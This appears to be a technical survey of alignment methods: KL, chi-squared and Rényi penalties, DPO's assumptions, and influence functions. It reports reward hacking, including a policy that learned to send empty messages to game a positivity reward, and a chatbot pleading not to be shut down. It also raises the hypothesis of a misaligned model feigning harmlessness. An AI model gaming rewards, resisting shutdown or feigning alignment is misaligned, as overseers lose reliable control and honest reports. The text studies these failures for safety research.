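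A policy with a small KL divergence from an imitator of people may still have a large divergence from the people themselves, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some harmful action, and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 cases but otherwise matches them. The people's divergence from the imitator, which imitation training tries to minimize, is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

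The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which combines every computable way of predicting behaviour. Each predictor gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of its program, and the weights are updated by Bayes' rule as data arrives. For any predictor in the mixture, the mixture also contains a variant that agrees with it until some event first happens, and from then on does whatever gets the most reward. If this switch takes 100 extra bits of code, the variant starts with at least 2^−100 of the original's weight. Data from before the event cannot change that ratio, because the two make identical predictions until then.

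When the event happens, the imitator still assigns reward maximisation a probability of at least 2^−100. A policy that switches to maximising reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, over its entire future. More training data barely helps. The extra data will include some of the simple events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

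Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network need not reserve any probability for such a variant. Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic, but argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. The extra code has to include a planning procedure, which would take at least hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats would fail.

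Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference. The policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward was another model's rating of how positive those replies were. The policy was built so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation of 256 tokens could not exceed a set limit. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages. These led to empty replies, which were rated neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty messages Mixtral also gave a high probability to more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently.

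In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the untrained model's conversations beat the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and the 10-nat policy's 85%. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the 20-nat limit made silence more frequent, even though the divergence per fragment fell. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend watching total divergence. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

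The experiment supports the step in the proof where a policy switches to simple behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple, since silence is simple whatever the reward.

Limiting total variation distance instead would not solve the problem, although it would directly bound the change in any risk. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the reference policy would never take it, whereas any finite KL limit forbids that. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

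One proposed repair replaces the reference policy with a cautious imitator, which uses several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the people is among those used, which is very likely at a suitable setting, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the people. This restores the link to trusted behaviour, but a KL limit is a weak guarantee, and nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

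### Chi-squared penalties

Other repairs keep the reference and change the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio makes a large one expensive even when few outputs have it. It also connects the penalty to the reward model's accuracy. Write e(y) for the reward model's error on output y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

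$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\,\big| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the typical error on the reference model's own outputs, which developers can estimate by having people check a sample. So this inequality has the right form to support a claim of closeness.

In the three-output example, suppose the rarest output's reward of 10 is a mistake and its true reward is 0. The typical error on the reference's outputs is 0.1. For the optimal policy under the KL penalty, 1 + χ² is about 4,260, which allows an average error of up to 6.5. The actual average error is also 6.5. If the penalty is instead half the chi-squared divergence, with β still equal to 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.809, 0.190 and 0.0011. The rarest output becomes 11 times as likely as under the reference, instead of 6,500 times, and the average error is 0.01.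 But if the reward of 10 had been real, this policy would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this contrast is general. When rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under KL can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. This restores a cap on the ratio like the quantilizer's, though the cap depends on R.

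"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, which changes one line of DPO, and proves that the trained policy cannot fall far short of any policy that the data covers well. The shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is 1 plus the χ²-divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference. For KL-based methods, the known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

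The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Its bound also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the reward range, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Bradley–Terry itself. The factor is about 55 when R is 2 and about 485 million when R is 10, and no preference dataset is large enough to offset the larger value.

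Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence from a different starting point. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference policy's behaviour. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated remainder, and a policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². It follows that

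$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. If ρ = 0.3, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). Unlike most guarantees discussed here, this one applies to true reward. To use it, a developer has to know the correlation, which again requires trusted judgements of a sample of reference behaviour.

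For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations the agent encounters and actions it takes in them. Small changes in what an agent does at each step can take it to situations that the reference agent never reaches, and a penalty on the actions alone may miss this. In all four of their tests (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF), penalties on the occupancy measure gave higher true reward than penalties on actions, and chi-squared often did better than KL. But they estimated the divergence with a second neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover that network's errors.

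### Rényi penalties

KL, chi-squared and the quantilizer's cap all belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

As α approaches 1 it becomes KL. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. A limit of δ nats at any order above 1 keeps an event of reference probability p at or below (p·e^δ)^((α−1)/α). For the one-in-a-billion event and 10 nats, the bounds are:

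| Order of the divergence | Largest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.52 |
| 2 (equivalent to chi-squared) | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.0003 |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 0.00002 |

Most of the protection that KL gives up returns by order 2.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this family to address catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 allows the average proxy reward to rise only by a finite amount, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers tails that shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling. A 1/t³ tail is too heavy for the theorem, but its variance is finite, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still limits the gain at order 2. The two policies with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats have order-2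 divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the order-2 divergence increases as a policy targets rarer and more extreme scores. Both results limit how much the proxy reward can rise, but neither shows that true reward improves.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, using a larger reward model as a proxy for true reward. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers between 6 and 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, scores from the larger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. All the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a heavier penalty, which a larger β would also have provided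 with KL.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find meaningless sequences of text fragments that an 8-billion-parameter reward model rated highly. Under the KL penalty, extreme rewards were more common than in a normal distribution, and scores from a separate reward model eventually fell while the targeted model's scores kept rising. A penalty of order 4 reduced both effects. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in ordinary text and in their own search, so whether the heavy-tailed theorem applies seems to depend on how hard the policy searches for the reward model's mistakes.

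## What direct preference optimisation keeps of its derivation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the reward model or reinforcement learning run that RLHF requires whichever divergence a developer penalises. Its derivation is exact, so it would lose nothing compared with RLHF if the derivation's assumptions held. Real training doesn't meet some of them, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

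### The derivation

DPO starts from the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. Under this formula, odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences.

The other ingredient is the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a total, Z. For a single prompt, solving for the reward gives

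$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\,\log Z + \log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big]$$

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. However, it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. Let y_w be the answer that people chose, y_l the one they rejected, and

$$h_\pi = \beta \log\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right)$$

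The probability that people prefer y_w is then σ(h) for the optimal policy, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reward has dropped out. DPO replaces π* with the model in training and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(h_\pi)]$$

The policy's implicit reward for an answer is β log(π/π_ref), and h is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, h is 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626.

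### What the equivalence assumes

DPO provably reaches the same policy as RLHF under four assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one set of scores for everybody.
- The network can represent the optimal policy.
- The comparisons cover the answers that the policy might give.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss, averaged over unlimited comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and annotators only compare the first two, so the preference data don't cover the third. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the first two. A policy that gives the third answer 98% of the time can still have the lowest possible loss, as long as it splits the other 2% correctly between them. In RLHF, the reward model would have to extrapolate to score the third answer, but the KL penalty would still discourage such a large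 shift from the reference policy.

Limited data causes a different problem, because the loss may have no minimum. If many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when h equals the true difference in reward. If there is only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as h grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Fisch and colleagues showing that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability. A reward model can diverge in the same way, but developers can then still use a KL limit to keep the policy near the reference.

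DPO also has a harder function to learn. A reward model only scores finished answers, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to the rewards its likely continuations would bring. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task with two-token answers in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, DPO's rate is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants. However, the proof of DPO's limit applies only when n is above roughly d², and at that size only an estimator that requires a great deal of computation has a provable advantage.

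Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. When data was scarce, separate reward models learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

No real network can represent every possible distribution over answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted choices best match people's real ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which answer DPO ranks highest.

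In one example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can only make A more likely by making B less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises θ, which makes B, the best answer, less likely.

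With β = 1, the results are:

| Method | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |
| AuxDPO | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 |

Here, DPO ends up worse than the reference model it started from, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward can't end up worse than the reference, because the reference is one of the policies it optimises over. The reference gives every answer a probability of a third, so poor coverage isn't the cause. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction.

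Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the dataset an adjustable bonus that counts towards the predicted choices but not towards the policy. A penalty restricts the bonuses to patterns that wouldn't change RLHF's solution. In the example, A and B must get the same bonus. A bonus of 1.5 for both accounts for A beating C, and the policy can then learn that B beats A. The proof that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution applies when β is large and the policy therefore hardly moves. At β = 1, AuxDPO recovers only about half of the possible gain, while at β = 10 the two solutions nearly coincide.

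Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback and tested how accurately it ranked good answers above bad ones on RewardBench 2. DPO reduced this accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. They didn't train any of these models with RLHF, so the results show that AuxDPO works better than DPO but not that it comes closer to RLHF.

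The reward model in RLHF can be too limited as well. Shi and colleagues compare the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, doesn't always match RLHF in this case. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use the faulty scores. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

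To test this, Shi and colleagues weakened the GPT-2-large policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was weakened.

### The conditional equivalence theorem

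Yang and colleagues argue that DPO has a further hidden assumption, that the RLHF-optimal policy itself favours the answers people prefer. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, β = 1 and the reward difference is 1, so 73% of people prefer the better answer. The reference model gives the worse answer eight times as often. The left side of the condition is then −2.08 and the right side is −1, so the pair violates it. The RLHF optimum multiplies the better answer's odds by e, which raises its probability from 11% to 25%, so the optimal policy still gives the worse answer 75% of the time.

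DPO reaches the same policy if 73% of the labels in its data favour the better answer and 27% favour the other. The loss is then lowest at h = 1, which again multiplies the odds by e. If every label favours the better answer, DPO pushes that answer's odds towards infinity and the two methods diverge, but this also happens on pairs that satisfy the condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds. Their proof that the condition is necessary relies on labels that all favour one answer, and doesn't use the fact that the condition is violated. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a new exception to the equivalence.

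The condition does identify a weakness that DPO shares with RLHF, which is that a poor reference model can outweigh a correct reward when the KL penalty is strong enough. In a similar example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a user values two answers at 1 and 2. The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the worse answer 77% of the time, even though the reward is the user's true utility.

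Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. These log-ratios are summed over tokens, so a difference in length between the two answers can be enough to make them large.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the reference model by training it on the rejected answers from 20–40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, DPO won 15–17% of comparisons after a correction for length. Their own method, CPO, which adds a margin in favour of the chosen answer, won 24–28%. This suggests that DPO has trouble recovering from a bad reference model, but they didn't test whether RLHF would have done better.

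### When users disagree

One set of scores can't describe people who want different things. Even if each person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, their pooled choices generally don't. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training then satisfies users even on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

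The bounds depend on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Let b measure this, so that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

This is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.5 for b = 5 and 5.0 for b = 10, because choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose b = 5 and one answer is worth 1 to 2.5% of users and nothing to the rest, who get 0.01 from any of the other answers. The preferences of the few devoted users and the many nearly indifferent ones cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but no amount of such data can identify it.

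Nash learning from human feedback achieves this optimal bound. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in a vote between their answers. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, and both do worse:

| Method | Distortion for large b, no KL limit | Distortion for large b, with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | about b/2 | about b/2 |
| Nash learning | about b/2 | about b/2 |
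| RLHF and DPO | at least about b, at most about b²/4 | can grow exponentially with b |

If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF and DPO may have no upper bound at all.

Three answers are enough to produce the exponential case. Let b = 10, and suppose nearly all users value answer A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Annotators almost always compare A or B with C, and hardly ever with each other. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but the few users who prefer B make it win slightly more often than A, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF and DPO choose B, although A has 500 times its average utility. Nash learning can't lose more than a factor of 5 in average utility here. The example requires comparison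 data very different from the reference model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

Nash learning's guarantee also still holds when a KL penalty replaces the KL limit. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it holds for any reference policy and any penalty strength, as long as the learned policy is compared only with policies that are no further from the reference.

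A policy can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The paper tests this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the exponential worst case, but the experiment involved only four options and no language model.

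### The practical case for DPO

DPO is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, so it takes less compute than RLHF, is more stable, and has fewer sensitive settings to tune. It improves models substantially even where its assumptions fail. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.2% to 28.9%.

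Larger studies that Shi and colleagues review fit their analysis. RLHF beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models when RLHF had a good reward model, but DPO did better in its original paper, where RLHF used a fairly weak one. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to which reward was better, the explicit one RLHF learns or the implicit one DPO learns. Developers can get some indication of this before running reinforcement learning by testing both rewards on preference pairs held out from training.

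## What influence functions compute once they are approximated

Unlike the KL penalty and DPO, which are used to train a model, influence functions estimate how an already trained model would have differed without one of its training examples. The sure way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, but doing this for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. Influence functions replace those runs with a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s for much simpler models.

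Alignment researchers want to know which training examples influenced a model's answer because the same answer can have very different causes. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, discuss a chatbot that begs its user not to shut it down. It might be piecing together passages from its training data, or reasoning from a detailed model of the world. In an extreme case, which they thought very unlikely for models of the time, a misaligned system might be giving whatever answers people expect from a harmless one. If the most influential training examples turn out to be stories about talking computers, it becomes more likely that the chatbot is imitating them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes methods of this kind under their general name,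 training-data attribution.

### The formula

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise J. To remove an example z gradually, subtract a growing share ε of its loss:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[\,J(\theta) - \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/N the example is gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

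$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The last step is to follow this slope in a straight line to ε = 1/N and multiply by the gradient of the loss on a test example:

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

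The training gradient, on the right, is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z pushed the parameters the other way, so removing z lets them move back. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move in each direction. They move far where the average loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The test gradient converts the move into a change in test loss. A positive result means the model would do worse on the test example without z.

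### A worked example

Suppose we estimate a number θ from the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² for each observation z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4, and its Hessian is 1. The gradient for the observation 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will move the estimate to 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. Refitting without it gives 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The formula divides −6 by 4 and the true calculation divides it by 3, because the formula still uses the curvature of all four observations when only three remain. With N observations, the predicted move is (N − 1)/N of the true one, which is 75% here and 99.9% with a thousand observations. The relative error also shrinks as N grows in more complicated models that meet the assumptions, because removing one example changes the objective by an amount proportional to 1/N, and the error of a straight-line prediction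 is proportional to 1/N².

Approximating the test loss as linear adds another error. For a new observation of 5, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 1.5, but it rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. This error also shrinks as N grows.

Neural networks usually require a damping term, a constant added to the Hessian. A damping term of 1 doubles the Hessian in the example to 2, and the prediction becomes 4 − 6/8 = 3.25. More data would not fix this, because the predicted move would stay at about half the true one for any N.

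### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes a unique minimum, but a network with more parameters than training examples typically has many, and retraining may end at a different one. It also assumes an invertible Hessian, but in a flat direction the curvature is zero and the formula divides by zero. Finally, it assumes that training reached the minimum, but developers often stop earlier to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the equation the derivation starts from is false.

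*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tests the method on language models, lists the same problems and adds that the standard repairs change what the formula estimates. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers can deal with most of the broken assumptions. The exception is that a small change to the data moves the parameters further and further from their original path as training continues, so the formula's predictions get worse with longer training, even when nothing in training is random.

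### Making the formula computable

Damping replaces H with H + λI, which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. This barely affects the predicted parameter change in directions where the curvature is much larger than λ, but halves it where the two are equal. The damped formula describes how the model would respond if its objective included a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for moving away from its trained parameters θ*.

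Away from a minimum, some curvatures may be negative, and damping only fixes this if λ is large enough. Researchers therefore commonly also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The Hessian combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs with the curvature of those outputs as functions of the parameters. G keeps only the first, which treats the network as linear near its trained parameters. For common losses, G's curvature is never negative. Take a model that outputs θ² and should output 1, with half the squared error as its loss. At θ = 0.5 the Hessian is −0.5, which would reverse the predicted move, while G is 1. At θ = 1, where the model is exactly right, both are 4. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two nearly coincide when a network predicts every training example almost perfectly, or is so wide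 that it behaves linearly. Otherwise G leaves out information about the curvature.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Older methods avoided storing it by approximating its effect iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each cost at least as much as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used a compressed form called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It relies on two further approximations, followed by a partial correction of the second:

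- EK-FAC sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero, so that each layer has its own block and a computer can invert the blocks separately.
- The gradient for each weight is the activation coming into the layer times a gradient signal coming back from its output. An earlier method, K-FAC, assumes that these two are independent, which lets two small matrices stand in for the whole block. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries and the small matrices have two million between them.
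- The independence assumption distorts the curvature. Suppose the activation is 1 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and the gradient signal is 1 on exactly the same half. The average squared product is 0.5, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages and gets 0.25. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the actual average along each of them.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate Hessian improves attributions even though the influence formula's assumptions fail. In small networks that classify 8-by-8 images of digits, more accurate Hessians consistently gave better attributions, and most of the loss in attribution quality came from the distortion that EK-FAC corrects.

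EK-FAC let Grosse and colleagues apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. They still had to hold the attention layers fixed, limit their analysis to models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and search only a fraction of the corpus, because calculating gradients for all of it would have taken as much compute as training the model.

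For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages for the plea against shutdown only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another about a man close to dying of thirst. Grosse and colleagues traced role-playing behaviour in general mainly to descriptions of similar behaviour, and took this as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. How much these results show depends on what the approximate formula measures.

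### The proximal Bregman response

By 2022, several studies had found that influence estimates for neural networks matched retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the formula is accurate, but for a different change to the model. They call this change the proximal Bregman response. If training stopped at parameters θˢ, the response to removing z is

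$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

D_i is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the one the model made at θˢ. If y is the new prediction, yˢ the old one and ℓ the loss as a function of the prediction, then

$$D_i = \ell(y) - \ell(y^s) - \nabla \ell(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

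When the loss is half the squared error, this is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The objective makes the model worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Retraining doesn't penalize distance from the old model.

In the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10, a damping term of 1 makes the proximal Bregman response 3.14. The damped formula gives 3.25, which is close to that response but far from the true value of 2. Without damping, the response would be exactly 2 because the estimate had converged.

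Bae and colleagues divide the difference between the influence function formula's prediction and the result of retraining into five parts. One, the warm-start gap, is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. Another, the proximity gap, comes from the damping penalty.

The non-convergence gap comes from training the model to match its own earlier predictions instead of the training labels. Suppose the estimate had stopped at 3 on its way to 4. Continuing without the observation of 10 would take it to 2, a change of −1, but continuing with all the data would have taken it to 4. Removing the observation therefore accounts for a change of −2, and the +1 from further training offsets half of it.

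The remaining parts are the linearisation error, from following a straight line, and the solver error, from inverting the matrix only approximately. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples in each setting, one at a time, and measured every part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
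|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the original assumptions, so the formula keeps its full justification there. For the transformer, the first three parts add up to about 150. The last two, which are the only parts that separate the formula from the proximal Bregman response, add up to about 8.

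Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The predictions' correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and their correlation with the proximal Bregman response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each correlation is based on only 20 removals, so the individual values are rough, but the difference between the two ranges is large. The predictions matched the proximal Bregman response less well on the order of the examples, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99.

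They regard the effect of further training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are in this respect more useful than retraining. In one test that supports this, they continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. Taking the difference raised the correlation with influence estimates from between 0.05 and 0.44 to between 0.52 and 0.92 across four datasets.

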